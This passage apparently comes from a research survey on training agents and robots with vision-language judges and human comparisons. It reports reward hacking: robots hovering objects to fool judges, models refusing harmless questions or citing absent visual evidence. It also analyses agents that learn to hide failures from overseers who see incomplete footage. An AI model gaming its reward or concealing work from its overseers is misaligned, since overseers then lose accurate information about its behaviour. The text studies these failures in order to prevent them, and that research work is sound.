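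The same viewer might have judged ordinary recordings of grasping almost perfectly. Training changed the recordings, because the agent repeated whatever the viewer approved. Suppose a robot puts the red mug on the tray in 1% of its attempts, holds it in the air above the tray in 4%, and fails in obvious ways in the other 95%. A judge with only an overhead view accepts the first two outcomes and rejects the rest. It therefore accepts 4 of every 99 failures, a false positive rate of about 4%, which is half the Universal Verifier's rate on the Browserbase recordings.

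Now a developer trains the robot to imitate the accepted attempts. If the imitation is perfect, the robot will hold the mug above the tray in 80% of attempts and put it down in 20%. The judge will accept every failure, so its false positive rate will be 100%, although the judge has not changed. If the robot had started with a 20% success rate and the same 4% of hovering, one round of imitation would have raised its success rate to 83%, because the judge's precision depends on how often the agent succeeds. Reinforcement learning can do more harm than imitation, because the agent also tries variations and may find mistakes that aren't in the original recordings.

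### Why false positives do more damage

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested this in three games where the true reward is rare: the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the survival game Crafter, and Minigrid, where the agent moves around a grid and handles objects. The agents also received rewards from CLIP-type models, which compared their behaviour with the current line of a written walkthrough.

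The researchers compared these agents with two others. One received only the game's own reward, and the other earned an extra reward, which uses no language, for reaching unfamiliar situations.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Judge that sees one frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
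| Judge that compares frames over time | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

Agents trained with extra reward from either judge did no better than agents trained without it, and they did much worse in Minigrid and Crafter. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned reward even for falling off cliffs. The judges also gave high scores when the researchers negated the instruction, reversed the recording, or showed only half of a two-part task.

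Huang and colleagues compared false negatives with false positives by building artificial judges whose mistakes they could control. One judge failed to reward some of the real subgoals. Another rewarded every subgoal but also gave a small, one-time bonus of 0.1 at each of a set of wrong places covering part of the map. The false positives reduced the agents' final scores more than the false negatives did.

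This comparison was somewhat uneven. Ten per cent of the places on a map is far more than ten per cent of a few subgoals, so the agents may have met many more false positives than false negatives. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that games with such rare rewards may exaggerate the harm. Still, there is good reason to expect false positives to do more harm. After a false negative, the agent can succeed again and may receive the reward next time, whereas a false positive draws it back to the wrong behaviour, where it learns little about the real goal.

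### The robot that never assembled the nut

In a more recent example, *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026), a simulated robot arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, received frames from the attempt so far and output 1 for success or 0 for failure. The robot started with a policy trained on expert demonstrations, then learned from the judge's outputs. Over five training runs, the reward from the judge rose, but the robot never completed the task. The judge could label an attempt a success as soon as the robot picked up the nut.

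This would have been hard to predict from the judge's false positive rate on recordings. On clips cut from expert demonstrations, the judge accepted only 5.3% of unfinished attempts, but it also accepted only 0.6% of finished ones, so an unfinished attempt was almost nine times as likely to earn a reward as a finished one. The clips also showed only what an expert had done. A learning robot makes many other mistakes, and the judge may have accepted those more often. To find out, a developer would have to test the judge on the robot's own attempts and repeat the test as the robot changes.

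Gumbsch and colleagues designed this experiment to make the effect easy to see. The judge gave a reward at every step, so a robot that found a pose the judge accepted could keep collecting rewards. In their main experiments, the judge gave a reward only at the end of each attempt. Most of the automatic judges still worked badly on four tasks in the same simulator, where true rewards produced peak success rates of about 60 to 80%. Training with RoboReward, which had the lowest error on recordings in the tests by Lee and colleagues, did not lead to success on any of the four. RoboReward had worked much better when Lee and colleagues used it to train a real robot arm, so a judge's performance in one setting does not reliably predict its performance in another.

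### Three ways to raise the score

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions about images, varying the reward, model size and training algorithm. These models answer once and do not act, so the results apply only indirectly to agents. In the main task, a model had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. A much larger model then judged whether each response had exploited the reward.

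The researchers distinguish three kinds of hacking:

- In decision hacking, the model makes whichever decision the reward favours. Here it refused harmless questions because refusals scored well.
- In evidence hacking, it mentions visual details to earn a bonus, whether or not they are in the image.
- In reward-form hacking, it gives the same high-scoring response whatever the image contains.

A computer-use agent could similarly declare a difficult task impossible, describe a confirmation page that never appeared, or end every attempt with the same confident summary.

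The table gives the percentage of responses that the larger model classed as hacking, on questions without deliberately ambiguous cases:

| What the reward checked | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the response, with a strong preference for refusals | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Keywords from the correct answer | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Keywords from the correct answer and for visual evidence | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

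Yao and colleagues call the simplest reward "outcome-only", but it did not depend on whether the answer was right, so its failures are not evidence against rewarding correct outcomes. Adding an answer check reduced hacking at every model size, and so did using a larger model, but neither eliminated it. With the answer check, the largest model's responses improved on average, but 26.4% of them were still worse than before reinforcement learning.

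In several settings, hacking was more common among responses whose reward had risen during training than among all responses. This suggests that training was producing the hacking, not just preserving behavior the models already had.

Adding the evidence check made hacking more common at every size, because a model can mention an object without having found it in the image. On a separate task with questions about charts, the researchers had a vision-language model check the evidence instead of matching keywords, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that extra evidence helps only if the check is reliable. That seems plausible, but the two checks were used on different tasks. On the chart task, the vision-language model that checked the evidence during training also measured hacking afterwards, so the trained model may partly have learned to satisfy that judge.

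The amount of hacking also depended on the training algorithm. In a stress test, the researchers gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and deducted 1 point for any other response. With GRPO, 48% to 53% of responses hacked the reward, depending on the size of the model. With RLOO, 67% to 68% did. With DAPO, the rate fell from 67.2% on the smallest model to 45.5% on the 8-billion-parameter one. On the smallest model, GRPO also raised the reward most slowly, so some of its apparent resistance to hacking might have disappeared with longer training.

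### Why one earlier study saw no hacking

Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking within their training budget, and their agents' true reward kept rising during training. Huang and colleagues also used CLIP-type models but got much worse results, so the type of judge cannot be the whole explanation.

One difference is that Baumli and colleagues ended an attempt at the first reward, whereas the nut-assembly robot could receive reward at every step. Another is that the judge in the nut task missed nearly all finished attempts, so a robot that assembled the nut by chance would probably not have been rewarded for it. The competing descriptions that Baumli and colleagues used may also have ruled out some near misses. Finally, their tasks, such as opening an app, were shorter than a game of Montezuma's Revenge and offered fewer opportunities to earn reward along the way.

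These explanations are tentative because the studies differ in several ways at once. A more informative experiment would change one feature at a time. It would also need to run long after the agent had learned the task, since an agent that has not found a mistake in its judge after a million steps may find one after ten million.

### Getting paid twice for the same progress

Step rewards create a further opportunity, because an agent can earn them without ever finishing. Suppose a progress score is 0 while the mug is on the table, 0.5 when the robot has lifted it, and 1 when it is on the tray. A developer could pay the robot the score itself after each step, or only the change since the previous step:

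| What the robot does | Total if paid the score | Total if paid the change |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts the mug, then puts it on the tray | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Lifts and drops the mug ten times | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 10 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 |
| Lifts the mug and holds it up for 20 steps | 20 × 0.5 = 10 | 0.5 |

If a robot's reward is the judge's score, it does best by never putting the mug down. If the developer rewards only the change in the score, dropping the mug cancels the reward for lifting it, and finishing the task becomes the best option.

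Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out the general rule in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They discuss an earlier experiment in which a simulated cyclist earned reward for riding towards its goal but lost nothing for riding away. It learned to ride in circles near the start. Their solution, potential-based shaping, adds the following bonus to the true reward whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′:

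F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ, the potential, assigns a number to every state. Here it could be the progress score. As in the formula for MONA, γ sets the weight of later rewards. Over an attempt that runs from state s₀ to state s_T, the bonuses add up to

F(s₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, s₂) + … + γ^(T−1) F(s_(T−1), s_T) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the start and the end is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the developer sets the potential at the end of every attempt to 0, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which is the same whatever the agent does. The bonuses therefore cannot change which policy is best under the true reward. This holds for any potential, even a completely wrong one, although a bad potential can slow learning.

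The guarantee depends on having a true reward, which a robot judged only from video does not have. If the only reward is the change in the judge's score, with γ equal to 1 and no reset at the end, the total is the final score minus the starting score. The robot can no longer gain reward by lifting and dropping the mug, but it will try to reach whatever final scene the judge scores highest. Under the overhead camera, holding the mug above the tray would raise the score from 0 to 1 and earn the full reward. Adding a separate reward for success would not help if the same judge decided when to give it, because the best policy would still be the best one according to the judge, which may not be what the overseer wanted.

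Other designs have the same limit. Milestone rewards make it harder to earn reward twice for the same step, but they depend on recognising the milestone correctly. MONA removes the incentive for tricks that earn reward several steps later, but the robot could still fool the judge with a single movement.

### Stricter thresholds

The simplest remedy is to accept fewer attempts. In *VLAW*, the judge had to be at least 80% confident to accept an attempt, and the robot's average success on five tasks rose from 46.0% to 86.8% over two rounds of training. Imitating only the successes from real attempts raised it to 75.2%.

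The threshold was only one of several safeguards. The researchers first fine-tuned the judge on real attempts labelled as successes or failures. They then trained the robot to imitate the approved attempts rather than to seek a higher score. Training lasted two rounds and the robot already succeeded almost half the time, so there was little pressure on it to exploit the judge's mistakes. The result therefore doesn't show how well the threshold would work in longer reinforcement learning.

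Imagined attempts can also mislead a judge that makes no mistakes about what it sees. When the researchers had trained their video-predicting model only on expert demonstrations, it predicted success for 11 of 20 interactions that had failed in reality, so a perfect judge of those videos would have approved all 11. Adding the robot's own attempts, including failures, to the training data reduced the number to one.

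Huang and colleagues combine a threshold with two other restrictions. They set the threshold using known successes, so that a chosen share of real successes should pass. The judge then pays only once for each instruction, and it pays less for instructions that it has been approving often:

reward = max(a − p, 0)

Here a is 1 if the score passes the threshold and 0 otherwise, and p is the share of recent steps on which the judge approved that instruction. If the judge approved "climb the ladder" on 30% of recent steps, the next approval gives a reward of 0.7.

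In Minigrid, these changes tripled the single-frame judge's score, from 12.4 to 37.5, but the exploration reward alone reached 55.5. The improved judge and the exploration reward together scored 57.7 in Minigrid, 0.267 in Montezuma's Revenge and 11.0 in Crafter. Compared with using the exploration reward alone, adding the judge clearly helped in Montezuma's Revenge, made little difference in Minigrid and nearly halved the score in Crafter.

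A threshold works only if the judge is less confident about its mistakes than about real successes. If the mug above the tray looks exactly like the mug on it, the judge will be equally confident about both. Raising the threshold would then reject real successes along with the fake ones.

### Correcting the judge with demonstrations

Gumbsch and colleagues use a few expert demonstrations to rewrite the judge's instruction before training begins. The simulated tasks needed three demonstrations each. The researchers cut every demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and stop at different moments, with a label for whether the task was complete by then. The method then repeats these steps 100 times:

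1. The judge scores the clips using the current instruction.
2. A second vision-language model receives the instruction, a labelled demonstration, the judge's error rates and some clips that it misjudged.
3. The second model proposes a new instruction.
4. The software keeps the new instruction if it does better on the clips.

"Better" means a higher value of

share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted

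The small weight makes avoiding false positives by far the most important aim. It also means the search could easily settle on a judge that rejects everything, since that would score 1.00 and a perfect judge would score only 1.01. The researchers therefore run the whole search ten times and choose the best result.

| Task | Failures accepted, before and after | Successes accepted, before and after |
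|---|---|---|
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3%, 0% | 0.6%, 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0%, 0% | 0%, 41.3% |
| Move a can | 26.1%, 0% | 100%, 68.8% |
| Fit a square nut | 1.4%, 0% | 33.3%, 6.7% |

The zeros look better than they are, because the researchers measured them on the same clips they had used to choose the instruction. The new instructions also improved training, which is more convincing evidence. In the square-nut task, the robot learned better even though the judge now missed 93.3% of the successful clips, which supports the view that false positives do more harm than false negatives. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the corrected judge worked about as well as a hand-written test of the robot's position.

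The new instructions do not always match what the overseer meant. Two of the instructions for closing a box also required the robot to lift the box off the table. Another, for pushing a mug under a coffee machine, required a green dot to be visible near the spout. Such conditions may help a particular model interpret a particular scene, but they could fail if the camera or lighting changed. However, the overseer can read the instructions before training and remove any condition that makes no sense.

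Expert demonstrations also contain few of the tricks that a learning agent might discover. A demonstration of the mug task would show the mug above the tray, so the judge could learn to reject that state if the camera angle made the gap visible. The demonstration would probably not show a hand placed between the camera and the object.

### Checking the evidence with other tools

Separate vision tools can check some of the agent's claims about what it sees. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (Tan, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents Argos, a system that does this while training a model to answer questions about images and videos. In its reasoning, the model gives coordinates for the objects it mentions, such as a red mug. An object detector then looks for a red mug in the image, and a segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to it. The claim passes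 if the coordinates fall on one of those pixels.

Argos combines three scores for an image. A is 1 if the final answer is correct, G is the share of points that pass, and Q is another model's estimate of how well the reasoning supports the answer. If the answer is wrong, the reward is 0. If it is right, the reward is

R = (A + G + 0.1Q) / 2.1

A response with a correct answer, three of four points inside their outlines and a Q of 0.8 earns a reward of 0.87. A wrong answer earns nothing, even if the model points accurately at irrelevant objects. Argos calculates the reward only once the response is complete, so Tan and colleagues do not call it a process reward.

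*Argos*, Microsoft's own account of the work, compares training with Argos to training with a reward for correct answers alone, starting from the same model, and charts the results over 15 training steps. With the answer-only reward, accuracy on new questions fell from about 0.54 to 0.50, and the model's pointing accuracy fell from about 0.39 to 0.1. With Argos, pointing accuracy rose to just above 0.5. Microsoft reports that answers also improved steadily, but the chart shows only a slight rise followed by a flat line.

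The improvement in pointing is unsurprising, since Argos rewards it directly. The fall in both measures under the answer-only reward is more interesting, but 15 steps is a very short test. In another small experiment, Tan and colleagues compared the full reward with the answer-only reward on eight benchmarks. Training with the full reward gave higher scores on seven, by 0.4 to 2.0 percentage points, and a slightly lower score on the other.

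Pointing is harder to fake than the keywords in the study by Yao and colleagues, because the model must give a location that an independent tool accepts. But the tool checks only that the named object is at that location. A robot holding the red mug above the tray could point correctly to both the mug and the tray. Argos would then depend on the answer check, which needs answers known in advance. A side camera or gripper sensor would be more useful, because either could show that the robot was still holding the mug.

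## How can behaviour be checked when nobody can put the standard into words?

A side camera can show whether the robot has let go of the mug, because the overseer knows what to look for. If the instruction is to lay the table nicely, more cameras won't help a judge that has no standard for "nicely". People may struggle to write down a standard for quite different reasons:

- The standard may simply be long. In one Minecraft task, an agent must not harm a village. This rules out attacking villagers, damaging houses and farms, taking animals from existing pens, and much else. Someone with enough patience could write most of the list.
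- It may depend on a fine degree or a shape. Someone who wants a mug's handle turned a little towards a guest can show the angle with a hand more easily than they can estimate it in degrees.
- People may recognise it only on sight. Most people can choose the more beautiful of two photographs of a waterfall, but few could write a definition that would make the same choices for them.

When people can recognise a good result only by seeing it, the overseer has to collect their judgements directly. This differs from a long standard, which can be specified by writing more, and a geometric one, which can be specified with a measurement or a drawing.

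### Four tasks in Minecraft

Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, designed the MineRL BASALT competition around tasks they expected to be hard to turn into a reward function. Entrants trained agents to play Minecraft, a video game in which players explore and build in a world of blocks. In many Atari games, an agent can easily guess the intended goal from the game itself, because it soon gets stuck or dies if it plays badly. This is harder in Minecraft, where people pursue many different goals.

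The competition ran in 2021 and 2022. Each task had a written description, from two sentences to a paragraph long, and no reward. The agent had to

- find a cave without digging down from the surface, and stop once inside;
- build a beautiful waterfall, then move to a good viewpoint and take a "scenic picture" of it;
- build a pen with a gate next to a village house and put at least two animals of one kind in it, without harming the village;
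- build a house in the style of the village, in a suitable place and without harming the village, then show it from all sides.

All four tasks are hard to specify in code, but most of their requirements are easy to put into words. A person can check the animal pen from its description, and a vision-language model could at least try. Only a few requirements, such as the beauty of the waterfall and the style of the house, have to be recognised on sight. Grouping the tasks together made sense in 2021, when specifying a goal usually meant writing code, but they pose different problems for a judge that can read a description.

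### From pairs of videos to a ranking

The organisers recorded each agent attempting the tasks in several game worlds. A human judge then watched two agents attempt the same task in the same world and chose the better one or declared a draw. TrueSkill, a rating system for games, turned these judgements into scores. It estimates each agent's skill and the uncertainty in that estimate, and updates both after each comparison.

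To combine the tasks, the organisers rescaled the scores on each one:

normalised score = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

Here x is an agent's TrueSkill score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores on that task. The 1 prevents the formula from magnifying trivial differences. If the agents' scores were nearly identical and σ was 0.1, dividing by σ would turn a lead of 0.1 into a lead of 1.

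*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2022 results alongside those of two expert human players, an agent that acted at random, and a baseline that the organisers trained to imitate human players.

| | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better human player | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
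| Other human player | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Imitation baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

On average, the winning agent was closer to the imitation baseline than to either person. It did worst on the animal pen, where it trailed both people by more than 2 points. The scores are relative, so they can't be converted into a share of tasks completed.

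*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), which collects recordings and judgements from the competition, reported that no agent had yet matched human performance on these tasks. Agents have since improved, and the gap may now be smaller.

The winning teams relied heavily on their own knowledge of the game. GoUp wrote fixed sequences of actions for building pillars, walls and doors, and trained image classifiers to find caves, animals and flat ground. The 2021 winner, KAIROS, also combined hand-written steps with a classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images.

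Agents trained on comparisons did less well. In 2022, KAIROS trained its agent partly on people's choices between videos and came ninth with an average score of −0.36, about the same as the baseline. Teams could use at most ten hours of human feedback when the organisers retrained their agents, so this result is weak evidence against learning from comparisons in general.

*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how another team, NotYourRL, ran short of time and had a program generate the comparisons for its reward model. The program ranked clips of people above clips of the agent, clips of the agent above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model learned to predict these rankings with over 80% accuracy on every task, but training the agent on its rewards produced no visible improvement.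 The model may have learned to recognise how people move in the game without learning what makes a good waterfall.

### What the organisers learned about judging

Comparisons can be noisy when agents behave alike. The top three teams in 2021 had average scores of 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and Shah and colleagues thought that a repeat evaluation might rank them differently. A public leaderboard based on fewer comparisons had ranked the teams completely differently. Because each score depends on the other agents in the group, the scores can't measure progress from year to year.

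In 2021, judges declared a draw in 80% of comparisons. In 2022, they did so in 28 to 31% on the cave and waterfall tasks, and in about 44% on the pen and house tasks. The cause of the change is unclear, because the agents had improved but the organisers had also switched from a small group of contractors to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

The organisers also began to require judges to explain every choice in at least 100 characters. They removed 417 answers with copied, irrelevant or otherwise poor explanations, leaving 3,049. Milani and colleagues found that this helped substantially and recommended it for future competitions.

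Judges also answered more specific questions, such as which agent chose a better location for its waterfall. According to Milani and colleagues, GoUp's agent created waterfalls at a rate closer to the human players' rate, but it chose poor locations and took poor pictures. These weaknesses appeared in the judges' answers, but a simple success check would have missed them.

### Turning choices into a reward

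To train an agent on comparisons, a developer has to convert people's choices into a reward. Christiano and colleagues, whose simulated hand learned to deceive its human viewer, did this with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If a reward model gives clips A and B total rewards of R_A and R_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)]

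Suppose clip A has a total reward of 2 and clip B a total of 1. The formula gives a 73% chance that the person chooses A. If A's total were 3, the chance would be 88%. Only the difference matters, so totals of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. If the person chooses B, training adjusts the reward model to raise B's total relative to A's. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the influence of a single careless click.

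They used this method to teach a backflip to Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The robot practised, trying to earn as much reward as it could from the current reward model.
2. The software selected pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and a person chose the better clip in each pair. It favoured pairs on which several versions of the reward model disagreed.
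3. The reward model learned from all the choices made so far.

After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat the movement. A person would have had trouble demonstrating this because the robot's body is so unlike a human's. The researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged the result by eye, so the experiment shows that the method can work but not how reliably.

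"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, and that the comparisons had to continue throughout training. In the video game Pong, agents trained only on early comparisons sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

*Preference Transformer* (2023) later taught Hopper a double backflip using 300 comparisons and a reward model that takes the robot's earlier movements into account. A reward model that used only the present moment failed because it could not track the number of rotations. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a person compared whole groups of movements at once, which produced 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes.

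The backflip is an imperfect example of a standard that nobody can put into words, because at least part of the goal can be written in code. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) used a hand-written reward function, which it credits to Christiano and colleagues, that gives Hopper more reward for doing more backflips in a given time. But counting backflips doesn't measure how good each one looks, and a person comparing clips can take that into account.

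### Marking the moments that matter

Comparisons work best when two clips show similar situations. Two long sessions with different rooms, conversations and requests are much harder to compare. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) therefore asked people to compare moments within a single recording.

The agent acted in a simulated house, where a person gave it instructions and asked it questions for five minutes. Raters later watched the recording from the agent's viewpoint and clicked to mark each point where the agent had clearly made progress or a mistake. When a person asked the agent to put a tissue roll in the bathtub, for example, raters gave positive marks for picking it up and for putting it there. Dropping an object on the floor would earn a negative mark. Raters made about 14 marks per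 recording, and more than five million in total.

If a rater places a positive mark between two moments, the method assumes that the rater prefers the later one. If the mark is negative, it assumes the reverse. A reward model then learns a value U for each moment, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(later moment preferred) = exp(U_later) / [exp(U_later) + exp(U_earlier)]

During training, the agent's reward for each step is the change in U, which works like the reward for changes in a progress score.

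This is process supervision in which raters identify the steps that helped or hurt but don't explain why. They mark finished recordings, so they judge the steps in hindsight rather than approving them in foresight.

In live tests, people judged 89% of the trained agent's sessions successful, which the paper gives as both 92% and 93% of the human success rate. The agent did better than one trained only by imitation, and succeeded about twice as often on a test of placing one object next to another. Another agent, trained on hand-written success checks for six simple tasks, did well on those tasks but poorly when people gave it their own instructions. This suggests the human marks captured something the hand-written checks had left out.

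The method can also be repeated as the agent improves. For a tower-building task, Abramson and colleagues collected 55,000 recordings, trained the agent, then collected another 66,000 of the improved agent and trained it again. After the second round, the agent scored higher than people on a set of tower-building tests. Few developers could afford to collect this much feedback.

Raters may also miss the value of a step that helps later. If they usually mark removing a block from a tower as a mistake, the agent may become less likely to do it, even when the tower is crooked and has to come down. Every mark has the same weight, so a small slip can count as much as a serious error.

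### Showing and pointing

People who can't describe a good result can sometimes produce one. *BEDD* includes 13,928 videos (about 361 hours) of people attempting the four BASALT tasks, with every key press and mouse movement. An agent can learn by imitating these people. UniTeam's agent searched the recordings for the situation most like its own and copied what the person had done next, until the two situations no longer matched.

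Imitation can miss a rare but essential action. The 2021 baseline learned to approach waterfalls but usually didn't build any. Shah and colleagues suspected this was because pouring the water takes up only a tiny fraction of the recordings.

Demonstrations are also less useful for checking an agent than for training it, since there are many good ways to build a house. An overseer could compare simple measures, such as the time taken. People needed about one minute to find a cave and six and a half minutes to build a house, so an agent that finished its house in ten seconds would be suspicious. However, Milani and colleagues warn against training on such measures, because an agent could easily exploit them. Human recordings are more useful for checking when judges compare them directly with the agent's recordings, as in the 2022 competition.

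The recordings also need checking. *BEDD* counts an attempt as successful if the player ended it deliberately, which 95% did. A player could therefore succeed with an ugly waterfall, or fail with a beautiful one by looking at it until time ran out. At least one player looked at a finished waterfall for three minutes.

People can specify some goals by pointing instead of describing them. *Steering Visuomotor Policy in Open Worlds via Cross-View Goal Alignment* (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2026) presents ROCKET-2, an agent that plays Minecraft. The user outlines an object in an image from their own view and selects an action, such as approaching or breaking it. The agent then has to find the same object from wherever it is standing.

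In one example, the user outlined a hay bale that was hidden from the agent behind a house. The agent used the house as a landmark, walked around it and found the bale. In another, the agent chose the outlined tree over a similar one nearby. That tree would have been awkward to describe in words, and the description might not have made sense from the agent's viewpoint.

Besides imitating people, ROCKET-2 learned to predict whether the target was visible and where its centre was in the current view. Learning to make these predictions raised its average success on three tasks from 65% to 94%. An overseer could also display the predictions during a run to check whether the agent was looking at the right object, although it might predict the target correctly and still act on something else.

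Two older agents, one guided by text and the other by example videos, succeeded less than 20% of the time on most tasks in the main benchmark. Cai and colleagues attribute this mainly to goals that didn't specify locations well enough. But in the same benchmark, other models produced ROCKET-2's outlines from written instructions, such as to hunt the sheep in the right-hand pen. So words were often enough to identify the target once a model had translated them into part of an image. Outlines drawn by people should help most when a description would fit several objects.

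Pointing also conveys only part of the standard. An outline around a patch of table can show a robot where to put the mug, but not how gently to put it down.

### Could better descriptions be enough?

There is a good case for simply writing better descriptions and rubrics. Describe and Assess turns a video into text before judging it, and ranked robot attempts more accurately than several judges that scored the video directly, so words can evidently preserve much of what matters in such tasks. The BASALT judges also explained their choices, and GoUp turned house-building into code.

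This approach seems right for standards that are merely long. A model can read a page of conditions about not harming a village, and the overseer can add a condition whenever an agent finds a new way to cause harm. Standards that involve fine degrees are more difficult. Cai and colleagues argue that language depends on prepositions to express spatial relations, and that prepositions can be vague. An overseer could write "within ten degrees of the guest" instead of "towards the guest", but the judge would then have to measure the angle from an image. Models have trouble with simpler spatial relations, so the overseer should test whether the judge can do this before relying on it.

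A rubric may not remove the difficulty of defining a standard that people recognise on sight. Judges using the BASALT form chose which house better matched the style of the village and which was better-looking. These criteria are reasonable, but they name the standard without defining it, so each judge has to supply their own definition. A vision-language model can answer the same questions using whatever preferences it learned in training, but someone still has to collect human choices to find out whether those preferences match the overseer's.

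Researchers could use the *BEDD* judgements to test how much a rubric misses, by trying to predict each judge's overall choice from the answers to the factual questions alone, such as whether the pen held two animals of the same kind. A written checklist would be enough for any task where these predictions were nearly always right. If they often failed on the waterfall and house tasks, the judges were probably responding to something the checklist did not contain.

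### What is lost without reasons

Choices are much quicker to collect when people don't have to explain them. Christiano and colleagues made 900 choices in less than an hour, while the 3,049 BASALT judgements took 273 hours. Much of the difference comes from longer videos and extra questions, but writing explanations also takes time.

The explanations make a judgement easier to audit. If a judge writes that the pen held two sheep, anyone can check that against the video. If the judge only clicks on the better video, an auditor can ask other people to compare the videos, but can't tell whether the first judge misread the scene. For instance, the clicks that approved the simulated hand gave no sign of the viewer's mistake.

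People can also dispute a judgement more easily when it comes with reasons. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a team may not be able to tell why human judges gave it a low score. The more specific questions they propose help only partly, because judges may respond to features that nobody asked about. This would matter more if such judgements had legal force. Shah and colleagues suggest that legislators who can't define a property such as fairness could require AI systems to match a "reasonable person's" idea of it. A company accused of falling short would want to know what it had done wrong, and it couldn't learn that from a thousand unexplained choices. Reasonable people might also disagree, as they concede about users' well-being.

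Finally, a reason can apply to cases that nobody has judged yet. If a judge writes that a new house should use the same materials as its neighbours, a builder in a desert village knows to use sandstone, even if every earlier example was made of wood. A reward model trained only on choices between wooden houses might just learn to prefer wood. Abramson and colleagues similarly note that their own reward model gives useful judgements only for behaviour close to what raters have seen.

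Written reasons can be wrong as well, since people may choose by instinct and think of an explanation afterwards. An overseer can test for this by checking whether the explanation predicts further choices. If a judge writes that they chose a house for its roof, the overseer can show them two houses that differ only in the roof.

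## What can an overseer do who sees too little or knows less than the agent?

Showing an overseer more of an agent's work helps if they saw too little of it, but not if they lack the knowledge to judge it. For example, someone who knows exactly how they want a table laid may approve a bad job because the camera missed a chipped plate, and another camera would help. But someone who watches a complete recording of an agent reorganising a company's accounts may still have no idea whether the agent got them right.

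Which problem an overseer has depends on whether they would judge correctly if given every camera angle, every log file and unlimited time. If so, they only see too little. Otherwise, they lack some knowledge or skill that the task requires. An overseer with ten minutes to review 300 screenshots is somewhere in between, because the evidence exists but they can't look at all of it.

### Rewarding what looks good

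Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, modelled an agent that learns from people who see only part of what it does. The person compares two attempts, as in the backflip experiment, but judges each one from incomplete footage. They form a belief about what probably happened and estimate the attempt's value from that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) · G(s′)

Here s is what really happened, o is the footage it produced, and G is the true value of an attempt. B(s′ | o) is the probability the person gives to s′ after watching the footage, and the sum runs over all possibilities s′. Ordinary training assumes that the person saw everything, so it treats G_obs as the true value and teaches the agent to maximise it.

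Suppose someone asks a robot to clear three mugs from a table into a crate. The crate is at the far end of the table, outside the camera's view. Each mug in the crate is worth 1 point to the person. The robot has time to put two mugs in the crate, or to push all three out of view and leave them beside it. It could also drag the crate into view first, but then it would have time for only one mug. Assume that a mug leaving the picture looks the same whether or not it ends up in the crate, and let q be the probability the person assigns to a missing mug being in the crate.

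| What the robot does | What the camera shows at the end | True value | Person's estimate | Estimate if q = 1 | Estimate if q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts two mugs in the crate | One mug on the table | 2 | 2q | 2 | 0.4 |
| Pushes three mugs out of view | An empty table | 0 | 3q | 3 | 0.6 |
| Drags the crate into view and puts one mug in it | Two mugs on the table, one in the crate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

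A trusting person prefers the empty table and so teaches the robot to hide the mugs, while a suspicious person prefers the mug they can see in the crate and so teaches the robot to waste time moving the crate. The preference switches when q is one third. No value of q leads the robot to put two mugs in the crate, because hiding three always looks at least as good.

The person would do better if they knew how fast the robot works, because they would then doubt that it had really cleared the whole table. If they gave an empty table no credit and two missing mugs 80% credit, their estimates would be 1.6, 0 and 1, and the robot would learn the right behaviour.

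Lang and colleagues give names to both failures, which they define by comparison with the best policy according to the true values:

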